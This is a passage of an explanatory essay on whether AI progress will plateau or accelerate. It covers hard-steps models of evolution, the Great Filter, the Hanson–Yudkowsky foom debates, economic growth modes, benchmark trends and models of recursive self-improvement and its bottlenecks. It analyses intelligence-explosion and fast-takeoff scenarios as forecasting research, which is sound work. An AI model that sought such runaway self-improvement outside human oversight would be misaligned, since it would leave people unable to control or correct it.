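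### Waiting for oxygen

All these calculations assume that each step had the same chance of success throughout the time it was possible. Mills and colleagues reject this assumption. The air contained almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen reached roughly its present level only 420 to 400 million years ago, when 91% of the Earth's history had passed. People can live permanently only where oxygen is above roughly 53% to 59% of today's level, and an open fire needs nearly 88%. On this account, humans appeared late because the planet was unfit for them for most of its history, and they may have evolved fairly quickly once it became habitable.

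Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps were unique. A step may look unique because the other lineages that took it died out and left no recognisable fossils. The first lineage to take it may also have occupied the available niche and shut out later arrivals. The ancestors of plants acquired chloroplasts by taking in photosynthetic bacteria more than a billion years ago. This was supposedly unique, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed them.

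In the previous section's terms, this explanation replaces the wait for a rare variant with a resource limit. It works best for large animals and humans. Complex cells probably needed less than half a percent of today's oxygen, and the air may have reached that level by 2.2 billion years ago. Yet the oldest widely accepted fossils of complex cells are about half a billion years younger. Oxygen levels also cannot explain when photosynthesis began to produce oxygen, although Mills and colleagues suggest that ocean temperature or the area of dry land may have affected that timing. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

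Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version in which the last two steps became possible only after oxygen rose. Short waits became more likely, but more than 60% of the probability still fell on waits so long that intelligence had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of arising. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson grants that every known step might have waited for the right conditions. But he objects that Mills and colleagues' account makes it a coincidence that the past gaps are about as long as the time remaining. The lengths match to within a factor of about two, and one such coincidence is hardly enough to decide between the two views.

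### Hard but not necessarily slow

A step can also be improbable without involving a long wait. Prokopenko and colleagues argue that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to Carter's original suggestion. In their view, language is an algorithmic bottleneck like the code because symbols are useless until others can interpret them. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find food, but bees cannot put one message inside another or combine messages into larger ones, so on this account they never developed symbolic language.

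Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that the route to such a code resembles a mountain ridge that dips to a pass. A ball rolling along the ridge moves towards the pass, but a slight push to either side sends it down the slope. Populations that leave the route settle into stable ways of life without the code, and may find it harder to return. The genetic code could therefore be very rare and still appear early wherever it appears. If that is right, the date of a step is weak evidence of its difficulty, and the constant chance per year in Carter's model is the wrong description. However, Prokopenko and colleagues have not simulated the transitions themselves and have only one history of life to generalise from.

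### The Great Filter

Hanson extended the chain of steps into the future. *The Great Filter* lists nine on the way from lifeless matter to a civilisation that visibly spreads through the universe:

1. The right star system
2. Molecules that reproduce, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Life with many cells
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
8. The present human stage
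9. A colonisation explosion

We see no sign that anyone has completed the ninth step. Hanson argued that a spreading civilisation would use whatever matter and energy it could reach, so we would notice if one had arrived here or rebuilt the nearby stars. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and he called the combined improbability of the steps the Great Filter. If most of the filter lies in the first seven steps, humanity has already been lucky. Hanson regarded signs of independent life elsewhere as bad news because they would suggest that those steps were easy and that most of the filter still lies ahead.

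The argument depends on the absence of colonisation, which is stronger evidence than the absence of radio messages. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that the Earth would have received a signal in 65 years of listening. The median chance was below 42% across a wide range of assumptions, and below 6% if other planets follow a timetable like the Earth's. So radio silence would be unsurprising even if other civilisations exist. Colonists, however, would have had billions of years to get here, so their absence is harder to explain, unless settlement of the galaxy is much slower or patchier than Hanson supposed.

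### Does a slow past imply a slow next step?

In the hard-steps model, the average gap between past steps depends on the length of the habitable window and the number of steps, not on how difficult each step was, because we observe the gaps only on a planet where every step succeeded. The billion-year gaps of the past therefore don't justify forecasting a long wait before the next great change. The next step may never happen. If its expected wait were 100 billion years, it would have a 1% chance of happening in the next billion years and a one-in-100-million chance of happening in the next thousand. The natural forecast for another hard step is that it will never happen here. A plateau of a few centuries would require a step with an expected wait of roughly that length, and the fossil dates provide no evidence of one.

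The model also describes blind search, in which a failed attempt does nothing to improve the next. In Hanson's example, the five-dial lock takes 100 hours on average because the person tries combinations at random and forgets them. Trying the combinations in order would cut the average to 50 hours. If each dial clicked when it reached the right digit, the lock would open in about 28 tries, or less than two minutes at the same pace. The long wait comes mostly from the lack of partial feedback, so it can't be used to estimate how long a search with such feedback would take.

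Mills and colleagues' explanation is more useful to the slow view, because a missing condition can delay a step without making it improbable. But oxygen accumulated slowly for reasons particular to Earth's chemistry and geology. To forecast a delay now, one would have to identify a missing condition that the next step still requires and estimate how soon it will be met.

Hanson expects any expansion into space to come in far less than a million years, too soon for another hard step of the trial-and-error kind. He thinks only short delays and steps that allow a single attempt remain. A filter among these would mean failure, such as a nuclear war that permanently ends civilisation. Prokopenko and colleagues similarly suggest that societies may collapse before they reach the stars if they cannot stabilise their shared institutions, and count advanced AI among the threats.

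Delay would not explain why we see no other civilisations. By Mills and colleagues' figures, even slow ships could cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, and the galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If a civilisation stalled at the present human stage for a million years, far longer than any plateau the slow view requires, the stall would last only 1% as long as the crossing.

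## Whether evolution's pattern carries over to machine intelligence

We can't forecast the next great step from the dates of earlier ones, but AI research might still follow evolution's pattern of long plateaus and sudden jumps. If it does, machine intelligence could stall for decades between advances. But the same pattern can also be used to argue that progress will be fast. Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued about this in 1998 and again in 2008, and much of the debate since then takes up their points.

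### The exchange of September 1998

The argument began on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would greatly extend human abilities. Yudkowsky had described a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite its own code. He proposed that, past a certain point, each gain in the program's intelligence would let it improve its code enough to produce another gain at least as large.

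In a message headed *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) asked what could support this other than a comparison with other cases of growing intelligence. He thought those cases suggested the opposite. A more capable creature can make any given improvement faster, but it has usually made the easiest large improvements already. Easy large improvements are also rare, so most growth comes from many small ones. Growth is also social, because the members of an economy improve together rather than alone.

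In reply, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this for human genetic evolution over the last 50,000 years. On longer scales he saw punctuated equilibrium, a term he used loosely for any long stability that ends in a sudden leap. A fundamental breakthrough makes several large gains possible, slow optimisation follows, and then the next breakthrough arrives. He called this "a series of breakthroughs and bottlenecks" and thought the history of AI looked much the same. He expected self-improvement to make the steps sharper. A seed AI would improve rapidly if each gain in intelligence was enough to sustain the next, and would otherwise get stuck, so he thought slow, steady progress was unlikely.

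Yudkowsky's forecast included a plateau, a long period in which programmers would add computers and adjust the code before the decisive breakthrough. He didn't say how long it would last, and the biological pattern can't be used to estimate its length, because mutation rates and oxygen levels don't limit programmers.

Hanson doubted that a few big insights explained progress in AI. He argued in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that half a dozen insights would fit on one page, and that anyone who understood the page should be nearly as good at AI programming as an expert. Yudkowsky wrote out five of them in a sentence each, and added that general relativity also takes two sentences to state and years to understand. They also disagreed about Douglas Lenat, whose program EURISKO was on Yudkowsky's list. Lenat had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins,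 and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of common-sense facts, which Yudkowsky thought had failed.

Later events favour Yudkowsky on Cyc, because modern AI is based instead on neural networks, another item on his list. But neural networks needed decades of faster hardware and many small improvements in technique before they could hold a conversation, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

Hanson's other objection concerned what jumps in a jump. The first modern humans in Europe, the Cro-Magnons, may have appeared suddenly by the standards of a million years, but their numbers did not rise a hundredfold within a few years. History, he argued, shows sharp changes in growth rates, not in levels. Yudkowsky answered that history contains no case of the feedback he had in mind. Evolution made people more intelligent, and their intelligence then improved their culture, but it did not go back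 and improve their brains. A self-improving AI would be different, with an equation of the form

y′ = P(y)

where y is its intelligence and y′ the rate at which that intelligence grows. He didn't expect a real AI to obey any such simple equation, and used it only to show where the comparison with people fails.

The equation alone does not determine how fast intelligence grows. If P(y) is proportional to y, intelligence grows exponentially. If it is proportional to y², intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is proportional to 1/y, intelligence grows only as the square root of time, so each doubling takes four times as long as the last. All three cases include feedback. Hanson's point about easy improvements implies that P rises slowly or even falls. He repeated the point on 27 September about changes to an AI's basic architecture, arguing that a programmer with a list of such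 changes would also try the best ones first.

By then Yudkowsky had given up the comparison with evolution. In a message of 17 September, he called reasoning by analogy worthless, including the analogies that supported his own side. He said he relied on technical knowledge of how such an AI would work. That position is consistent, but it means evolution can't be used as evidence for either forecast.

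### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a blog in late 2008, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement. Hanson chose Douglas Engelbart's team as a past case of a small group using its own tools to make better tools. Engelbart proposed using computers this way in 1962, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Yet the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of today's software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

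Yudkowsky attributed the difference partly to how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. Engelbart's team produced better tools, but their users' brains stayed the same. A program that rewrites itself changes the part that does the designing. The work of Engelbart's team is therefore good evidence that a loop of improvement can exist but have little effect, and weaker evidence about a loop that includes the designer.

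*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines a dialogue between two observers who have seen the universe up to the first humans, but have never seen intelligence. They discuss what brains with language might do. Believer expects them to design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic objects that evolution takes millions of years to produce anything complex, and that chimpanzees, which share 95% of the hominids' genome, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. Skeptic reasons carefully but reaches a badly wrong conclusion. Yudkowsky meant the dialogue as a warning against dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd, and didn't claim that it made a fast takeoff probable.

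Hanson accepted that an innovation can give one group an overwhelming lead. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other on Earth, whereas farming and industry produced less extreme winners. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily. A farmer can copy a neighbour's plough in a way that a chimpanzee cannot copy a human gene for a better brain. If AI developers can copy one another's methods, a breakthrough should help the whole field and not only the group that made it. Such copying affects who benefits from a jump more than the size of the jump.

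### The argument from human evolution

Behind the dialogue is an argument that many writers have since used for a sudden takeoff. It has five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but the human brain is three or four times larger.
2. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, perhaps 1% of the time since animals first had neurons.
3. Humans now have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees.
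4. A small improvement in brains therefore produced an enormous gain in ability.
5. AI resembles brains closely enough that a small improvement could have the same effect.

There is little dispute about the first three. The fourth relies on a threshold effect. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this effect with nuclear fission. If each neutron in a pile of uranium causes an average of 0.99 further neutrons, a million neutrons dwindle to about 43 after a thousand generations. If the average is 1.01, they grow to about 21 billion. The physics is the same in both cases, and adding a little more uranium is enough to move the pile from the first to the second.

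Size alone is unlikely to be the threshold for AI. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, from 2023, is 1.8 trillion. By that estimate, the growth amounts to five or six increases proportionally as large as the one between chimpanzee and human brains. The models became far more useful, but no single increase produced a gap in ability comparable to the one between chimpanzees and humans. The companion to the book suggests other possible thresholds, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. Yudkowsky had also moved away from brain size. The outline of his later report, in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference between *Homo sapiens* and the much earlier *Australopithecus* to better "software".

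#### Culture

A common reply to the fourth step is that brains improved gradually and the large gain came from culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans were the first to pass on a significant amount of it, by teaching their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes.

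The essay argues that AI developers have left no such reserve. They put most of their computing power into training a few large models, rather than training billions of separate systems and deleting what each has learned before making one small change to the design. The human jump came from removing a bottleneck that AI never had, so it gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. A fast takeoff is still possible by other means, according to the essay, such as AI systems that do AI research, but it would probably be less abrupt than the arrival of culture.

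The exact factor of 100,000 means little, because one adjustment in a brain and one in a genome are not the same amount of learning. The mechanism is more convincing, and it may apply to AI more than the essay suggests. A model that solves a hard problem for one user typically doesn't remember the solution for the next, so much of what it works out in use is lost. If developers found a reliable way to retain it, they would remove a bottleneck somewhat like the one culture removed. The gain would probably be smaller, because models already learn from most of what people have written down.

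#### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano offers a different explanation, which Richard Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology or science, because these skills did little for their survival, so simple changes that would have greatly improved them could go unused for millions of years. Once conditions began to reward these skills, the changes evolved quickly, which looks like a jump. AI developers have wanted useful systems from the start, so they should have found most of the simple changes already.

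*Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* turns this into a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always selecting those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should progress much more smoothly than humans did. The essay leans slightly towards the opposite view, that even deliberate selection would produce a late and sudden rise, but nobody can run the experiment. Christiano's reply also depends on whether developers know what to select for. A company that rewards good answers to short questions may neglect an ability that matters only in projects lasting months, and later find that this ability was easy to improve.

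#### What designers can do

Engineers can also make improvements that mutation almost never produces. Bacteria may take a thousand years to acquire two mutations that are useful only together, but an engineer who suspects that two changes work together can make both in an afternoon. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Believer calls this ability abstraction, meaning that a brain can use a few trials to learn something about designs it hasn't tried.

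For the same reason, the amount of computation in evolution's search is a poor guide to how much AI will need. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated in 2020 that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that the count should also include the bodies and surroundings on which selection acted, atom by atom. The essay's total is 10⁷⁰ operations, although multiplying its own figures gives about 10⁶⁰. Cotra's total and the essay's are both far out of reach, but engineers don't have to repeat the search, because they can study brains that already exist.

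Design should shorten plateaus, but it should also make jumps smaller. If engineers adopt improvements as they go, fewer can accumulate and take effect all at once. An idea that nobody has had yet could still cause a large jump.

### Byrnes's undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that one such idea remains, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". This would be a learning method far more powerful than any now in use, and he thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, lack it. His evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which has roughly 100 million similar units that in his view all run more or less one learning algorithm. The plan for the whole brain must fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain design went on to invent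 farming, science and rockets, which had no direct connection to survival on the savannah.

Byrnes expects most of the field to make little progress towards this method until someone finds it. He guesses that once a system based on it does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario of a fast takeoff, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train such a system to human level. He estimated, with little confidence, that the date was "probably 5–25 years" away.

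One objection is that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes responds that some simple ideas came late, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but he concedes that sudden breakthroughs with large new capabilities are rare in technologies with great potential for profit. Another objection is that language models may reach superintelligence first. Byrnes says flatly that they won't, and expects this to become clear fairly soon.

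The cortex shows that there is at least one learning method that researchers don't understand. It is weaker evidence that the method is easy to describe, and weaker still that superintelligence would follow a first success within a few years of work. People with modern brains lived for most of the last 200,000 years without writing or metal, so the core of intelligence, if there is one, took a very long time to produce rockets. A machine could skip much of that delay by reading what people have written, but reading would bring it only to what people know now, and superintelligence requires going well beyond that.

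Byrnes's argument partly supports the slow view and partly counts against it. A missing idea plays the same role in machine intelligence as a rare variant does in biology, so the wait could be long and would end without much warning. But Byrnes's range for the wait is 5 to 25 years, which is short compared with the centuries that some slow forecasts require, and progress afterward would be about as fast as anyone has proposed.

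### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had a stage theory of his own, based on economic history. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, which he posted to the mailing list in June 1998, described the world economy as a sequence of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He finished the first version of a paper on this theory, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), three days after the exchange with Yudkowsky began.

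Nobody measured world output in the Stone Age. The economic historian Brad DeLong had estimated it from population, on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence until recently. Hanson took DeLong's figures, replaced the earliest ones and got a series of 54 points that starts two million years ago. In a revision of 2000, he fitted the series with a formula that combines an old sector of the economy, x, with a new one, y, that grows faster:

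output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, total output is the sum of the two sectors' outputs. When a is large, output follows whichever sector is bigger, and the economy switches abruptly from one growth rate to the other. When a is close to zero, the sectors depend on each other and the switch is slow. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, which competed for the same land, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

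The table combines that fit with the figures that Hanson used in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Mode | Doubling time of output | Speed-up over the previous mode | How long the change took | Doublings within the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 224,000 years | About 150 times faster than the growth of animal brains | Not known | 9 |
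| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | A few thousand years | 7 to 8 |
| Industry | About 15 years as observed, 6.3 years in the fitted formula | About 60 times as observed, 145 times in the formula | A few centuries | 9 to 10 by 2008 |

Each change of mode took less time than the previous mode needed for one doubling. Output kept growing within each mode, so these stages are not plateaus like those in the fossil record. The growth rate stays constant within a mode and jumps between modes, as Hanson had argued against Yudkowsky.

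Hanson estimated in the 2008 article that if a further mode followed the same pattern, the economy would double every week to every month. This range comes from applying a speed-up of 60 to 250 times to the fitted formula's doubling time of 6.3 years. Applying it to the observed doubling time of 15 years gives three weeks to three months. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the change is already overdue. If it lasts for 16, as the growth of animal brains did, the change should come by about 2075. Hanson thought the most likely cause would be machines that can replace human labour, and he favoured computer copies of human brains over programs written from scratch.

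A theory of stages thus implies a very short timeline. Even if the next mode doubled output only every two years and lasted twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, it would end after forty years.

The evidence for such precise numbers is thin. The 54 points contain only two changes of mode, or three if the growth of brains counts as a mode. The foraging rate rests mainly on estimates that about 10,000 people lived two million years ago and a few million at the start of farming. Hanson also tried simply adding up four exponentials. The fit was almost as good, but the next doubling time ranged from about 18 days to four years. He tested both formulas on the data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The formula he preferred predicted only 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of industry about forty years too late.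 In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a faster mode within a century.

The stages may not be real. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the successive doublings of world output since the year 0, which took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. That looks more like a long acceleration than a switch between two fixed rates. The next doubling, up to 1995, took 20 years, and the one after it took longer still. This slowdown counts against any theory of acceleration, especially Hanson's preferred formula, in which growth should by now be moving towards a doubling every six years. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that elaborate models of such poor data teach us more than a verbal argument would.

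Yudkowsky made a more basic objection in *The Weak Inside View*, one of his 2008 posts, where he warned against extending a trend past a change in its cause. Human engineers, whose brains all run at about the same speed, produced past economic growth, so that trend may not hold once the engineers are machines. He also questioned whether output was the right thing to measure. Farming fed a hundred times as many people, he wrote in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, but they probably didn't accumulate ideas a hundred times faster. He thought it mattered more that farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing. Hanson was not very confident in the sequence either. An unsigned reply to *The Weak Inside View*, apparently his, puts the chance that it will not continue as before at between a quarter and a half.

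### Jumps and trends in AI progress

Other technologies provide more cases to study than human evolution does. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden advances in many long-running trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* lists ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors of 1987. The list shows that large jumps happen but are unusual. It can't be used to estimate the odds of a jump in a technology picked at random, because the group looked where it had reason to suspect jumps.

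Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

AI benchmarks differ in the same way. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games with no instructions, whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April) that the best AI system scored 0.5%. Its *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gave that model's score as 30.2%. By early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own tools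 for managing the model's memory, so the 37-point gap came from the change of harness rather than from progress over time.

A broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows no such leap. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the top score as 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, close to Epoch's estimates of 14 or 15 for the trend since 2024.

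Both records can be accurate because a benchmark responds to only part of the range of ability. Suppose a game requires 50 correct moves in a row. A player who gets each move right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of games, and one who gets each right 99% of the time finishes 61%. Epoch's index allows for this by treating the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

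Here A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how steeply the score rises with ability. If ability grows by 15 points a year, four models released six months apart would score 0.0015%, 0.5%, 63% and 99.8% on a steep benchmark (s of about 0.78). Ability rises by 7.5 points each time, but only the second step, when the score goes from 0.5% to 63%, looks like a sudden breakthrough.

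The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this picture surprisingly well. Measured by the logarithm of the odds, which turns the S-curve into a straight line, the top score rose by roughly one unit a month both from March to July and from July to September. Three scores from two companies can't establish a trend, but they do show that a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% needn't involve a sudden jump in the underlying ability.

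An index also averages over jumps that happen at different times, much as fitness in Lenski's bacteria rose along a smooth curve made of small steps. A leap in all abilities at once would still show up, but none has since 2023. Epoch did find that the top score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This is a change in the growth rate rather than the level. Hanson expected that kind of transition, but with growth speeding up by a factor of 60 to 250, not 1.9.

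A smooth index doesn't rule out sudden economic effects, which may come only once systems can finish a job unaided. It is better evidence against the claim that AI has already plateaued. But the index covers only three and a half years, in which nearly all the leading systems were large language models, so it can't show whether progress would stall if that approach stopped improving.

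## Bottlenecks in research: whether self-improvement compounds or stalls

Epoch's index has risen steadily, but companies have also rapidly increased their spending on chips and staff. AI systems now do some of the research themselves. If their help makes each advance bring the next one sooner, progress could speed up even if spending stopped growing. But research tends to get harder as it goes on, and it requires computing power as well as thought.

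### The feedback loop

The usual model of this loop tracks software efficiency, which doubles when a given level of AI ability needs half as much computing power. The key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort means doing as much work on the problem again as everyone has done so far.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so effort per year doubles. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one did. It therefore takes

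2^(1/r) / 2

times as long. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter, and if it is below 1 they get longer. The table shows how long ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings with a fixed stock of chips | Ten doublings if the stock of chips doubles every year |
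|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | 4.3 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years | 8.5 years |

If r falls from 1 to 0.5, five years become five centuries when the stock of chips is fixed, but a growing stock limits the delay to about six years because the new chips supply the extra effort that harder research needs. So a low r does not stall progress unless growth in computing power also slows a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 3.3-fold a year, faster than the table assumes.

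*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the self-improvement loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Improvements amplify one another when the number is above 1, a threshold that is not tied to any particular level of AI ability. Progress can be rapid below the threshold if it has other causes. The loop can also cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, so a smooth trend is weak evidence that the loop is harmless.

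The table also treats improvement as continuous, although developers need time to train and test each new model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle of improvement takes the generation time. He shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be very fast without this. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first doubles ability, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight and so on. Ability never becomes infinite, but after two years it has grown about 69 billion-fold.

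### Estimates of r and of a software-only explosion

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both rates were fairly steady. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied related methods to several kinds of software and estimated r at slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error.

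For AI models, Cunningham and colleagues set r at exactly 1, because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. But one study they list estimates that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, and another estimates tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, r would be 0.83 using the first estimate and 2.1 using the second. The existing data therefore don't show whether r is above or below 1.

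Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research group Forethought, estimated in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) how fast AI would progress once AI systems could do all AI research and only software improved. They let r range from 0.4 to 3.6 and guessed that automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. They also assumed that software efficiency could grow by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reached a limit. They found about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

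A critic said the formal presentation might lead readers to mistake crude estimates for evidence. The range for r supports this criticism. At 0.4 each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, and at 3.6 only 0.6 times as long, so the inputs cover both a stall and an explosion. The percentages mostly reflect how much weight Davidson and Houlden gave to each possibility. Even their more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one year, might not be enough to reach superintelligence if the remaining distance is large.

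### Work that does not speed up

The model so far assumes that AI speeds up all of the research. Imagine instead a project that takes 100 weeks, of which AI can shorten 90. It does this work a thousand times faster, so the 90 weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the other ten weeks stay as they were. The whole project now runs about ten times faster:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000) ≈ 9.9

If AI can speed up 90% of the work in a research project, the remaining 10% keeps the whole project from running more than ten times faster, even if AI does its part a million times faster. Raising the share that AI can speed up would help much more than making AI faster. If that share were 99%, doing it a thousand times faster would make the project run about 91 times faster. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

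Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people could not review the code as fast as Claude wrote it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers in general. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Amdahl's law would give roughly this result if coding made up a little over a third of the work needed for a release and nothing else sped up.

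Bottlenecks are a strong objection to forecasts that apply the speedup of one task to all of research. They are a weaker argument for long delays, because a developer who finds that review is the slowest step has a reason to automate it. Even if a tenth of the work could never be automated, research could still run up to ten times faster, and at that speed it would do a century's work in ten years.

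### Whether thinking can replace computing power

Experiments may be harder to speed up than code review. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train models with it, which takes chips and time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. If a million AI researchers had to share the same chips, they might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

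Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If L is the amount of thinking and E the computing power for experiments, a standard formula for research effort is

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

When σ is zero, thinking cannot replace experiments. When it is below 1, extra thinking can speed up research only up to a limit, and at 1 or above there is no limit. The next table shows how much faster research would run with more thinking and the same computing power, if the two start out equally important.

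| σ | With 1,000 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Their second took into account the growing size of the leading models, which increases the computing power needed for each full-scale experiment. That estimate was about −0.1, effectively zero, which would rule out an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

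The two versions differ over whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that new methods have improved efficiency more at large scale than at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case in which ability, C, depends on the quality of the methods, A, and the computing power used for training, T:

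C = min(A, T) × T

If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until T grows. But they also suggest another explanation for the finding, that researchers expected ever more computing power and so had reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

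Davidson made a similar reply in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If chips were scarce, AI researchers would choose work that needs fewer experiments, such as small tests, improvements to data, or software that helps existing models use tools. They could also plan each experiment more carefully, and more efficient software would reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Davidson added that as models grew, companies could run fewer full-scale experiments relative to their total computing power, but progress did not slow.

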